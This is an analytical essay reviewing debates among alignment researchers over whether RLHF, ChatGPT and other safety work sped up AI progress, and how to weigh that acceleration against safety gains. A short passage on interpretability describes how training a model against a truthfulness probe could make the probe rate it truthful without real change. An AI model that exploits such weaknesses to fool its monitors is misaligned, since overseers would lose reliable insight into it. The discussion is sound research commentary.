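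The paper contains a better figure for Ngo's purpose. InstructGPT, presumably in its largest version, won 73% of comparisons with the supervised model. Reinforcement learning therefore added a good deal to imitation, at least in the contractors' judgment, but this is not evidence that it helped as much as a hundredfold increase in size would have.

Ngo also mentions an objection from Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, that InstructGPT was probably fitted too closely to its raters' preferences. In the paper, contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, which is some reassurance, but they came from the same suppliers and may have had similar tastes. Ngo first wrote that the objection didn't change his point much, then conceded in the comments that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

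### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a version of GPT that could browse the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers John Schulman, a reinforcement learning researcher there, describing WebGPT as an alignment project. The idea was roughly that a model would be more honest if it could look things up, and several alignment researchers joined the project. Another former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team replied that they had argued against this justification at the time.

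Someone who was on the WebGPT team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the browsing, which had been unreliable. Ngo also understands that it inherited much of WebGPT's code. These are recollections, one of them secondhand, though nobody in the thread disputes them. Ngo doesn't remember whether or how the ChatGPT team justified the launch on safety grounds, but guesses that they expected someone else to release a chatbot if they didn't.

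OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to a Reuters report quoted in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

### Was RLHF the reason ChatGPT succeeded?

Christiano published his defense that same month, writing that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious faults. This baffled Habryka, who thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment.

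Christiano answered that other differences mattered much more. Ordinary users could talk to ChatGPT directly, while GPT-3 had been mainly a tool for developers. ChatGPT was also much easier to try, and it reached people who hadn't noticed how good language models had become. The underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3. Christiano thought that training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

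Habryka doubted that anyone could have written good enough examples. He argued that RLHF gave developers finer control, especially over controversial remarks, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought their main problem was that the underlying models were far weaker.

Two OpenAI models come close to a direct test of how much RLHF improved capabilities. Text-davinci-002 had learned to imitate answers that reviewers rated highly, while its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained using reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. OpenAI might also have changed the training data between the two, in which case RLHF wouldn't account for all of it. Text-davinci-003 came out only days before ChatGPT, so many people who were amazed by ChatGPT may have been comparing it with the older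 model.

Habryka also cited Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, as evidence. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had used RLHF. Ngo later used Sydney as evidence too, but stated as fact that it had no RLHF.

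A third commenter suggested that RLHF improves good answers fairly little and does much more to prevent terrible ones. That would explain why the average comparison looked modest. It would also make RLHF commercially important, because a large company may cancel a chatbot over a few shocking conversations. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had expected RLHF to fail on DeepMind's chatbot. Ngo quotes him as saying afterward, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Habryka seems closer to right on this point, although a chatbot carefully trained by imitation might still have sold well.

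### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano was sure that people would have adopted RLHF sooner or later. He expected Schulman's team would have done it, or something equally good, without him. Habryka pointed out that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without any other capabilities-focused company building its own RLHF system, excluding Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was closer to two and a half years, which makes his point a little stronger. Habryka also guessed that Schulman, who cared about safety, would have dropped the work if Christiano had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, because Schulman wanted to make useful things.

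The early RLHF chatbots at all three companies came from one small network of people. Irving, for example, led work on Sparrow, DeepMind's RLHF chatbot, after leaving OpenAI. Sparrow therefore doesn't show how soon others would have built such chatbots without this network. They might have started within months, or not for years.

Another commenter tried to turn the replaceability argument against Christiano, saying that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Someone, evidently Christiano, replied that most science matters because it makes things happen sooner or differently, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair answer, but by the same reasoning, "someone would have done it eventually" can't excuse the acceleration. If having RLHF earlier helped alignment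 researchers, it presumably helped product teams too.

The benefits Christiano has in mind are mostly to later research. He thinks it is hard to work on difficult alignment problems until someone has implemented the basic solutions. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also need a model that learns from expensive human feedback. And he thinks a field that avoided everything useful to companies would never learn how to put its ideas into practice.

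Christiano also concedes that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on GPT-3, and that he had expected debate to show interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than it turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He finds this the most compelling argument that his work had little impact. He thinks the best argument that safety researchers did harm is that they helped train language models in the first place.

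RLHF also drew objections unrelated to speed. Some critics feared that it would hide a model's visible faults and leave the deeper ones in place. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that if companies didn't have it, they would cover up the same faults with cruder fixes. Others thought the approach could never align a very advanced AI. Christiano agreed that this would be a powerful objection if true, since it would remove most of the benefits he claimed, but he didn't think anyone had shown it.

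### Ngo's history of three companies

*What just happened* describes RLHF as part of a larger history in which alignment researchers helped build the language models themselves. Published papers support the outline of this history. For the details, Ngo relies on quotations from two books, his own memories, and his judgments about people's motives.

At OpenAI, Amodei led the effort to scale up GPT-3. According to Ngo, Amodei justified scaling partly by its value for alignment research. In Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, Amodei says that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. In Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Irving similarly recalls that when the team couldn't get language models to follow instructions, it decided to make the models stronger. Mallaby lists Christiano among the supporters of aggressive scaling, but Christiano told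 Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2.

Ngo recalls that the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about general AI mostly expected it to come from agents in virtual worlds. Mallaby also credits Irving's arrival with turning the company toward language. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and Irving then led Sparrow while others continued the scaling. The Sparrow paper's title presents Sparrow as alignment work, but Ngo thinks it was also important for DeepMind's later Gemini models.

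Anthropic's first paper, in 2021, described a general language assistant as "a laboratory for alignment". Ngo objects that the team was building an assistant in order to have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer. The paper partly supports this description. It says that researchers had long had an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because they had no capable general-purpose AI to study, and that large language models had removed the excuse. The team described its work as alignment research, and it was also building a forerunner of Claude.

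Ngo's argument is weaker when he infers motives. Some researchers had argued that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than reinforcement learning. Alignment researchers at all three companies later added reinforcement learning to their language models, so Ngo concludes that the argument was probably insincere. But someone could honestly believe that a model trained mostly on human text, with some reinforcement learning at the end, is safer than one trained by reinforcement learning from the start.

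Ngo withdrew one such inference. He had originally criticized Amodei in his essay for being unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which had helped convince academics that general AI was plausible. One commenter replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and another said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo explained that he had no inside information and had relied on Amodei's position as team leader and senior author. He still suspected that the source was being too kind to Amodei.

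The retraction doesn't affect the papers, models and job moves in the history, which are enough to show that people who called their work alignment research helped create the modern chatbot. Ngo argues more broadly that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning as a result. He no longer sees any widely used definition under which alignment research is reliably good for the world. But he doesn't claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad overall. His main criticism is that people who set out to advance alignment more than capabilities often did the opposite, and then reasoned badly about it.

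### Was the safety work worth it?

Marks, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, took the charge personally, as someone who would have made many of the same choices as Christiano. Marks wrote that if those choices had made things worse, that would be a reason to change course. But Ngo seemed to assume that the benefits were close to zero, which Marks didn't think was obvious.

Marks argued that today's AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly refrain. They also write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. Marks thought that building AI from language models had probably contributed a lot to both. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of this to luck. Marks accepted that luck had played a large part. Neither offered a way to work out how much credit the research deserves.

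Marks also defended RLHF as a sensible first experiment. If a team skips RLHF, tries debate, and finds that the model improves, the improvement may have come from debate or just from the human ratings used with it. A team that has already tried ratings alone can tell the difference. Ngo replied that this reasoning focuses too much on which method works, and that researchers could learn many more interesting things by studying debate itself. This doesn't really answer Marks's point, since even a researcher who only wants to understand debate has to separate its effect from that of the ratings.

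Some of Marks's own research at Anthropic makes models more valuable, and publishing it would mean arguing with colleagues who want to win the commercial race. Marks compared such work to designing better targeting systems in wartime, hoping to spare civilians but knowing that the systems will also make the army more effective. Ngo liked the analogy and added that if the targeting systems attract enormous new investment in weapons, the people who wanted to prevent the war have lost control of their project.

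Others objected that Ngo hadn't measured the harm. One commenter pointed out that the people he criticized had never denied that speeding up AI was bad, other things being equal. They thought other effects could outweigh the harm, so showing they were wrong requires some idea of how large the acceleration was. Ngo answered that such counterfactuals are too hard to evaluate, so he concentrated on the quality of people's reasoning.

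Ngo shifted slightly toward thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. A commenter had mentioned that Yudkowsky, who was not enthusiastic about this style of research, had praised an early RLHF paper. Someone else specified that it was the follow-up on summarizing text, and that Yudkowsky had liked how the team measured the way the method broke down when pushed too far. Ngo called this "a surprising and useful datapoint".

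### Spillovers from interpretability

Interpretability researchers found parts of Transformers, called induction heads, that detect when a piece of text has appeared before and predict that it will continue the same way. In 2022 the designers of H3, an alternative to the Transformer, based a small test on this ability. H3 belongs to a family of networks that keep a running summary of a text instead of looking back at every word. Earlier networks of this kind did badly on this test and a related memory test, so the designers built H3 to pass both. A small version that included two ordinary Transformer layers predicted text slightly better than a Transformer of the same size.

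In this case, a finding about how one network works internally helped people design another, H3. But the memory test did not come from interpretability research, so the designers might have discovered the weakness without it. H3 also didn't replace the Transformer.

Developers can also use interpretability during training. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic identified patterns of internal activity linked to traits such as sycophancy, and adjusted them during training to keep a model from acquiring those traits. This improved safety while hardly lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge, but there is no sign in the result that capabilities improved.

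A different danger is that training against an interpretability tool may make the tool less reliable, which would be a loss for safety whether or not the model became more capable. A commenter on Christiano's post described a hypothetical example. One model is trained with a reward from a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether it is being truthful. A second model learns to copy the first one's answers exactly but is never trained against the probe. The commenter expected the probe to rate the first model as more truthful, even though both give the same answers.

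Some spillovers are probably unavoidable if researchers want to test their understanding. Marks thinks practical applications are a good way to tell real insights from illusory ones. If someone claims to have found the part of a network that causes a certain mistake, the obvious check is to change that part and see whether the mistake goes away. If it does, the researcher has also improved the model.

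### How much sooner did AI advance?

The published estimates range from days to years, partly because they answer different questions.

| Possible cause of faster progress | Estimated speed-up | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | Christiano, in the comments |
| The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | Habryka |
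| Everything done by the AI safety community | At most 24–48 months | A commenter on Ngo's essay |

All of these figures are estimates. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so his extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring general AI forward by a week or two. Habryka estimated a longer time, mainly because he expected the new money to go more directly into general AI and saw some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share of his estimate at least four to eight weeks.

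Both estimates date from early 2023, before anyone knew how much companies would spend on AI. This may be why even Habryka's figure seems small for something Ngo calls one of the most acceleratory events in the history of AI. Ngo cites a calculation that investment in AI accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Nobody knows how much of this would have happened without ChatGPT. Another company might have released a similar chatbot a few months later, and investors might have reacted the same way.

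It is also unclear how far language models would have come without alignment researchers. A participant in the 2023 thread noted that ordinary language researchers at Google invented the Transformer, and that Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on pretraining such models was unrelated to alignment. Two of the most important ingredients would therefore have existed without alignment researchers. They contributed more to the decision to scale these models up and to the training that made them pleasant to talk to. Someone with purely commercial motives could have done both, but nobody knows when that would have happened.

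In at least one case, people kept a discovery to themselves. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to reason step by step before it answers. According to Ngo, the independent researcher Janus knew about it more than a year before it became widely known. Ngo understands that she didn't publicize it for fear of speeding up capabilities. A commenter had also urged EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, to keep quiet about it, but said it was unclear whether this had made any difference and wasn't sure about doing it again. Other people found the technique anyway. Publicity might have brought it into general use a year earlier, or most developers might have ignored it until their models were good enough to benefit.

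## How much should a side effect on capabilities count against a project?

People who knew exactly how much RLHF sped up AI could still disagree about whether developing it was a mistake, because they might disagree about how much safety progress makes up for a given amount of acceleration.

Hendrycks wants safety researchers to avoid capabilities externalities, the gains in general capabilities that come as a side effect of safety work. One way to apply this advice is to prefer projects with a high ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress. Christiano, in the LessWrong thread where he and Hendrycks argued about honesty, proposed a subtraction instead:

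score = safety progress − X × acceleration

Acceleration here means how much sooner advanced AI arrives, and X is the rate at which someone would trade safety progress against acceleration.

### Ratio or difference

Christiano compares a project that produces 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capabilities with one that produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, where a unit of either takes about the same amount of labor to produce. The second project's ratio of safety to capabilities is infinite, so anyone who chose projects by that ratio would prefer it even if the first produced 1,000 units of safety.

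If one unit of capabilities causes one unit of acceleration, the larger project scores 10 − X and the smaller one scores 1. The larger project is better whenever X is below 9.

| X | 10 safety, 1 capabilities | 1 safety, 0 capabilities | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 1 | Larger |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | Larger |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Smaller, though the larger one still does some good |
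| 12 | −2 | 1 | Smaller |

The ratio is still useful, because a project does more good than harm whenever its ratio is higher than X. It would also be the right way to rank projects if the only limit were on total acceleration. Suppose safety researchers had agreed never to bring AI forward by more than a month in total, and had enough people for every project. They should then start with the highest ratio and work down the list until they had used up the month. But the number of safety researchers is also limited, and someone who spends a year on the smaller project can't spend it on the larger one.

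### What X would have to measure

X is the amount of safety progress that makes up for one unit of acceleration. If people measured safety in researcher-years and acceleration in months, X would be the number of researcher-years worth as much as one more month before AI becomes dangerous. Safety researchers and governments could use that month, but the delay would also postpone whatever good AI would do. Someone who expects AI to go well might even give X a negative value and count acceleration in a project's favor.

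A rough calculation suggests that X could be quite small. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the world produces 900 units of capabilities progress and 100 units of safety progress a year. One extra unit of capabilities then brings dangerous AI forward by 1/900 of a year. If the only harm is the loss of the safety research that would have happened in that time, that loss is 100/900, or about 0.11 units. For X to reach 9, losing a year would have to be as bad as losing 8,100 units of safety progress, or 81 years of safety research at the present rate.

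X might be much higher than 0.11, though. If the safety field keeps growing, losing a year at the end would mean losing more research than the field does in a year today. Institutions also need time, and some research may be impossible to speed up. Measuring progress by labor also misses lucky discoveries that take one person a month and change the whole field.

People also disagree about what to count as acceleration. Hendrycks accepts that safety work could hasten danger without improving capabilities, because companies are more willing to deploy systems they consider safe. He thinks this effect is very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly, and that anyone who worried about every indirect effect would have to stop talking about AI risk, since that also draws attention and investment to AI. This is a good argument against banning work for its indirect effects, but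 under Christiano's rule those effects should still count in proportion to their size.

### How much do safety researchers speed things up?

Christiano complained that he had seen no reasonable back-of-the-envelope calculation to justify so much concern about side effects. He guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities might speed it up by only about 3%, because of crowding and because so much depends on compute. He called this a rough argument and said people should look at the facts of each case.

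Over ten years, a 1% speed-up would bring AI forward by about five weeks, and a 3% speed-up by about three and a half months.

The reasons behind the guess are sound but limited. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains why doubling the number of researchers doesn't guarantee twice the progress. Two factories can make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams may discover the same algorithm, and the second discovery adds almost nothing. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that half of recent progress came from more compute and half from better software. If so, Christiano's 3% implies that 10% more researchers would speed up software progress by about 6%, which is plausible but depends on two guesses.

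Another participant in the thread replied that some of the most valuable ideas come from safety researchers, who are unusually good at picturing what general AI would be like, and gave Christiano's own work on human feedback as the main example. Christiano answered that clever ideas mostly make little difference, and that the field keeps overrating them compared with spending money on larger models. He thought safety researchers had accelerated AI almost entirely by correcting this mistake sooner than others would have, especially with GPT-3. But he didn't consider this a side effect of safety work, because people who cared about safety had deliberately built something they expected to be a big advance.

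This makes the 1% estimate easier to defend but less useful. Some of those people justified GPT-3 partly on the grounds that it would help alignment research, so an estimate that excludes GPT-3 may miss the most important case.

Ngo thinks headcounts are even more misleading. In the comments on *What just happened*, he says that people who think clearly enough to take alignment seriously can produce orders of magnitude more capabilities progress than equally smart mainstream researchers, even without trying to. He offers no measurement, and a few famous cases can't show what a typical safety project does. But if the effects are that unequal, an average of 1% is a poor guide to a project that might advance capabilities as much as RLHF did.

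### Work that nobody can hurry

Nate Soares of MIRI occasionally hears people defend their research by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks such research usually does more harm than good, and that people who defend it this way miss the harm because they ignore the difference between parallel and serial work. Adding people speeds up parallel work, but serial work takes a certain number of years however many people join, because each step depends on the one before.

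In Soares's toy model, aligning a general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces, so 180 people working in parallel could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. Suppose general AI is 26 years away, and a project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but makes AI arrive two years sooner. That leaves only 24 years, so the 25-year pieces can no longer be finished in time and alignment can't succeed.

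The harm from losing two years depends on when AI would otherwise arrive, so no fixed X can describe this situation. If AI were 40 years away, the loss would do no harm, but if it were 26 years away, no amount of parallel work could make up for it. Since nobody knows the date, the harm has to be expressed as a probability. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. Bringing it forward by two years turns success into failure only if it would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now, which has a 5% chance. The project is worth doing if finishing the parallel work raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points.

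Soares's clearest example of parallel work is studying how an existing AI thinks, which many researchers could do at once. His example of serial work is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. He compares this to general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, both of which he thinks required someone to withdraw for years and rework the basic ideas. Sometimes a field needs a new generation that has learned a flawed framework and is young enough to replace it. If alignment needs three rounds of this, hiring many researchers in the final five years won't be enough.

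One LessWrong commenter doubted that this kind of work can get far without progress in capabilities, because testing a theory of how advanced agents learn requires building an agent that learns that way. If so, some steps in the serial work are themselves capabilities research, and slowing that research delays the rest.

AI systems that do research quickly might also shorten the wait. In Forethought's model, AI systems think 30 times as fast as people, so 25 years of thinking would take ten months. But people would have to trust an AI's conclusions about how to align AI. Experiments would also still take time because, as Epoch AI points out, they involve steps that must run one after another, even with extra chips.

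Soares is right that person-years of parallel and serial work aren't interchangeable. It is much less certain how much serial work alignment needs, and whether anyone can usefully do it now.

### Does one person's restraint matter?

In *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, Rob Bensinger and Soares conclude that capabilities work is currently a bad idea. Soares thinks the whole world would ideally pause work that brings general AI closer until people understand alignment better. No individual can arrange that, but anyone can give the world a little more time by not shortening timelines, even if nobody else does.

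The commenter who doubted the value of purely theoretical work also thought that this advice would mostly reach the wrong people. General AI might arrive slightly later if OpenAI stopped, but a bright PhD student's stopping would have about zero effect. A student who avoids every promising idea also learns less about AI, and may come to believe that dangerous AI is closer than it is because they never found out that most of those ideas don't work. The commenter recommended trying to set a record on an Atari benchmark, and not publishing any result that seems dangerous.

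Christiano's figures give some idea of what "about zero" means. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities, and 10% more people would make progress 3% faster. One more person adds 0.01% to the workforce, which makes progress about 0.003% faster. Over ten years, this brings AI forward by less than three hours.

Someone else objected that most people's effect on anything important is close to zero, including their effect on alignment, so students should compare their small effects on alignment and capabilities instead of treating only the effect on capabilities as zero. The objector agreed that students should try out their ideas and could keep an unexpected breakthrough private. The objector also thought that most machine learning PhDs hardly advance capabilities, because better general models soon make their narrow methods obsolete.

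A few years of useful safety research would probably matter more than those three hours, but that defense applies only to students who go on to do that research.

### Can acceleration help safety?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes a race to build general AI but sets out two reasons for thinking that alignment research depends on frontier models. Results from weak models may not carry over to AI with human-level or superhuman abilities, and more capable models could do some of the alignment research themselves. If slowing capabilities research also slows alignment research, a month of delay is worth less and X is smaller.

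Although Christiano tolerates side effects, he is wary of deliberately building more capable models to study them sooner. A project advances capabilities more when that is its goal. Safety researchers can also do the work today's models allow and prepare for stronger ones. He thinks most of the apparent benefit of having stronger models now comes from making easy discoveries first, and those discoveries would be just as easy later. But people who refuse all work with side effects may never make those discoveries.

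Soares imagines a conscientious capabilities researcher who promises to pause when AI is almost dangerous. The researcher expects the best minds to move to alignment once they have a real misaligned AI to study. Soares doubts that the pause would last long, because several groups tend to make the same discovery, companies publish or leak their secrets, and excited people persuade themselves that it is safe to continue. Even if many researchers did move to alignment, they would mainly speed up the work that can be done in parallel.

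*"Endgame Safety" for AGI* raises the same problem for people who would leave safety research until the last stage. Researchers will know more about the systems by then, but they will be in a hurry because someone less careful may deploy first. Hiring ten times as many researchers won't make conceptual work go ten times as fast. All this suggests that some safety researchers should work with the best models available, but it is a weak reason for them to build better ones.

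The overhang argument, which doesn't depend on what safety researchers need to study, is that faster progress now might make the most dangerous period last longer. If AI reaches a given level earlier, the world has fewer chips at that point, so progress beyond that level is slower. One defender of the argument, in the comments on *What just happened*, says everyone agreed that faster progress would also make the period start sooner. The defender thinks months with nearly dangerous AI are especially valuable, because both research and politics become easier when people can see what they are dealing with.

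An invented example shows when this works. Suppose a new training method produces an AI that can assist researchers when used with 1 unit of compute, and one that could overpower people when used with 100. The world has 1 unit now, and its supply grows tenfold each year.

| What happens | Helpful AI arrives | Dangerous AI arrives | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the method in two years | Year 2 | Year 2 | None |
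| They find it now, and chip supply grows as before | Now | Year 2 | 2 years |
| They find it now, and new investment makes chip supply grow 100-fold a year | Now | Year 1 | 1 year |
| They find it now, and the helpful AI improves the method enough to make up for the missing chips | Now | In 3 months | 3 months |

If chip supply grows as before, finding the method early only helps. The dangerous AI arrives in year 2 either way, but people get two years with the helpful one first. If the method's success attracts investors, the dangerous AI arrives a year sooner, and people get only one year with the helpful one. The defender concedes that impressive demonstrations could undermine the argument by attracting investment.

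Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a possibility close to the last row. Once AI can do all the research needed to improve AI, progress might keep accelerating even if the number of chips stayed the same. The defender replies that progress would still be slower with fewer chips. That is true in the example, and three months is better than nothing, but gaining those three months means losing 21 months of total time. The defender agrees that people have to weigh the earlier start against the slower progress.

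The argument also requires people concerned about safety to leave at least one input to AI progress alone. Ngo calls the problem a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the supposed limit on progress is always whatever input safety advocates haven't yet found a reason to speed up. Christiano preferred a world in which training a transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, since a low starting point leaves more room for a sudden increase. Others worked on getting visas for AI researchers, or considered starting a Europe-wide AI project. In the example, finding the method early helps only because chips take two years to catch up, so speeding up chip production reduces the benefit.

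One commenter replied to Ngo that chip production would have taken off whenever the race began, and faster if it had begun later. If so, a delay would have gained less time than it seems. The commenter wanted someone to quantify this, but nobody in the thread did.

Competition can also use up the extra months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing means giving up some safety for speed, which makes safety research less likely to succeed. A company with no close rival could spend six months examining a model before training a stronger one. If a rival is three weeks behind, the company will be tempted to skip most of that work, and to do the same with the next model. Work that intensifies a race may therefore leave less time for safety research at every level of capability, even if the chips would have allowed more.

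### Would someone else do it?

People who accept that acceleration does harm may still argue that someone else would soon have done the same thing. This argument is most convincing when rivals are close behind. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo on LessWrong, gives examples from Epoch AI's capabilities index. In July 2024, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later, xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 and was one point behind o3-pro. At the later rate of 14 points a year, one point is less than four weeks of progress. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all stopped in July 2025, xAI could have carried on from nearly the same place.

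These figures are much weaker evidence about earlier decisions. Meta and xAI built these models after other companies had shown that scaling worked and after ChatGPT had brought in investors. We can't infer from their closeness in 2025 where they would have been without those developments.

The argument that someone else would do it anyway also fails when the people who would step in are relying on it themselves. Ngo says that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the main rivals who might have done so instead were also researchers who said they cared about alignment, and they were telling themselves the same thing. If three groups each go ahead because they expect the other two to, all three predictions come true, but none of the groups learns whether they could have agreed to wait.

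Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the same trap between countries. As supporters of racing see it, each of two countries gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 points instead of 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this picture leaves out much of the danger of racing, including the danger to the winner. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible, partly because a country's behavior affects what its opponent does.

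If people subtract the acceleration that would have happened anyway, they should do the same for safety progress. One commenter on Ngo's essay argued that companies will fix easily visible problems once those problems get in their way, so fixing them earlier gives the world no extra time. Suppose, in Christiano's example, that companies would soon have produced 9 of the larger project's 10 units of safety themselves. The project then adds only 1 unit, and for any positive X it is worse than the smaller project, unless its capabilities gain would also have come anyway. Another commenter replied that a problem may be visible enough for a company to start work on it long before it is visible enough to make the world wait for a solution, so early work could still add something.

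Ngo recommends choosing as if you were deciding for many more people than yourself, because others may copy you or reason the way you do. He expects people who follow this advice to be less willing to join a race or take a job at a harmful company in order to reduce the harm. But one commenter used similar reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that if everyone worried about AI risk had stayed away from AI development 15 years ago, Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have continued more slowly, and the people in charge might have known little about the danger.

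The commenter who had defended the PhD student made a rough estimate for a similar case. If 20% of capabilities researchers, all of them very concerned about alignment, moved to alignment work, AI might take 5% to 10% longer to arrive. That would add six months to a year to a ten-year wait, far more than one student's three hours. But the remaining researchers would be the ones least likely to listen to a warning, and the commenter thought the harm from losing the worried 20% would outweigh the benefit of the delay.

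## How does vague use of the term mislead arguments about what to avoid?

Asking what would happen if 20% of capabilities researchers moved to alignment assumes that people know who counts as a capabilities researcher. Arguments about capabilities research often shift from one activity to another, and the shift is easy to miss because the same phrase covers both. One way to catch it is to replace "capabilities research" with a specific activity and check whether the argument still holds.

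### From training frontier models to anything useful

In 2023 the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities. Eleven answered, and 80,000 Hours published their answers anonymously in *Anonymous advice*. Expert 3 argued that if humanity gets general AI well before it knows how to aim it, humanity will probably kill itself with it, and that the main effect of working on capabilities is therefore to bring that day closer. Expert 3's rule of thumb was "don't advance capabilities", or at least do so only in private.

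The argument holds for training a larger frontier model, if one accepts its premises. It fails for adapting an old open model to sort insurance claims. That work also counts as advancing capabilities under 80,000 Hours' definition, "making AI systems better at some specific skills", but it hardly brings general AI closer. Expert 3 probably wasn't thinking of insurance claims, but the rule doesn't exclude them.

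Making a frontier chatbot better at following instructions is a harder case. Expert 6 pointed out that this makes a model more useful without much improving its understanding of the world, and people generally see such understanding as a main source of misalignment risk. But a better chatbot also earns money, which its maker may spend on a larger model. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had followed these debates for 15 years, thought advances in safety and alignment almost always shorten timelines, because companies immediately use them to sell products and build tools for their own developers.

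So adding a premise about money can sometimes repair the argument against useful work. That premise needs its own evidence, and it is much weaker for an insurance tool from a company that trains no frontier models. Even where the premise is true, it doesn't show that improving the chatbot does as much harm as training the larger model. If any acceleration were enough to rule out a project, most alignment research would have to stop too. Another forum commenter compared this standard to asking people who work on renewable energy to prove that their research emits no carbon.

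### From a blurred line to no line

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same vagueness. Expert 8 encouraged people worried about AI risk to consider areas that look like capabilities, partly because the distinction is "so fuzzy as to often not be useful". An analyst at 80,000 Hours wrote something similar on the Effective Altruism Forum, adding that people had been rather bad at predicting which research would help safety. The analyst inferred that speeding up some, and perhaps many, kinds of capabilities might reduce risk, though a reader called this absurd.

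The inference is reasonable if the work is interpretability. Expert 8 noted that many people had come to see interpretability as a valuable bet for safety, after giving it much less attention several years earlier. People who had avoided it because it might also improve models would have missed something useful. But the inference fails if the work is training a frontier model with ten times as much compute. Everyone expects that to produce a more capable model, and the difficulty of classifying interpretability doesn't change that.

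Expert 8's examples of promising areas that may look like capabilities research include robustness and continuous learning. Robustness research often makes a model worse on average, but a model that kept learning on the job as people do could be much more capable. Someone who accepts the argument for robustness may therefore still reject it for continuous learning. Expert 8 still wanted funders and other big actors to consider how their money affects the balance between safety and capabilities.

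A related argument is that safety is one kind of capability, so work on capabilities must also be good for safety. A LessWrong writer replied that going to the moon is a special case of getting away from the earth, and a ladder gets you farther from the earth, but this is no reason to build ladders to reach the moon. The writer added that the two goals can conflict. For example, a network that stores many concepts in overlapping patterns can do more on average, but an attacker can exploit the overlap.

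### Counting heads

Some people worry that programs meant to bring researchers into AI safety also supply staff for capabilities work. In a forum thread about this, a commenter used made-up numbers to defend MATS, a program that trains safety researchers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sent 500 people into each field, the totals would become 10,500 and 1,500. The ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1, which the commenter thought was much better.

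The ratio improves even though the program has added 500 capabilities researchers. It would also improve if MATS sent 4,500 people into capabilities and only 500 into safety, because 10,000 to 1,000 would become 14,500 to 1,500, or about 9.7 to 1. Almost any program would improve a ratio that starts at 10 to 1.

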